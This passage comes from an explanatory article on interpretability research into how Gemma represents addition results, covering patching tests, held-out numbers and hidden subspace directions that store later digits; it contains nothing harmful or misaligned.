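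The patching tests also held out problems rather than numbers, so the result 52 could appear in the fitting data as 17 + 35 and in the test data as 20 + 32. To test held-out numbers, Juan and colleagues compared positions instead. They fitted maps on 80 of the 100 possible results and used them to identify the other 20, in a part of the subspace that doesn't directly affect which digit the model writes next. The maps gave the right number 75.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% after shuffling. However, the earlier search for the subspaces had used all the numbers, including those 20.

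This hidden part of the subspace also addresses the worry that tasks look alike only because they lead to the same output. Nine of the 22 directions capture the influence on the next digit, and the other 13 are hidden from it. Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time, and the hidden directions store the rest of the number until the model writes it. Patching them alone produced the other problem's answer only 3–6% of the time, but they can still affect later digits. When the researchers combined the nine directions from a problem with the answer 52 and the 13 hidden ones from a problem with the answer 57, the model wrote 5 and then usually 7. Across such pairs, it gave the answer from the hidden directions 69% of the time.

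Juan and colleagues left multiplication out of these comparisons because its control over the answer is more spread out and changes from layer to layer. A single map at one layer may therefore be too simple a test for addition and multiplication, which Hu and colleagues found in separate groups.
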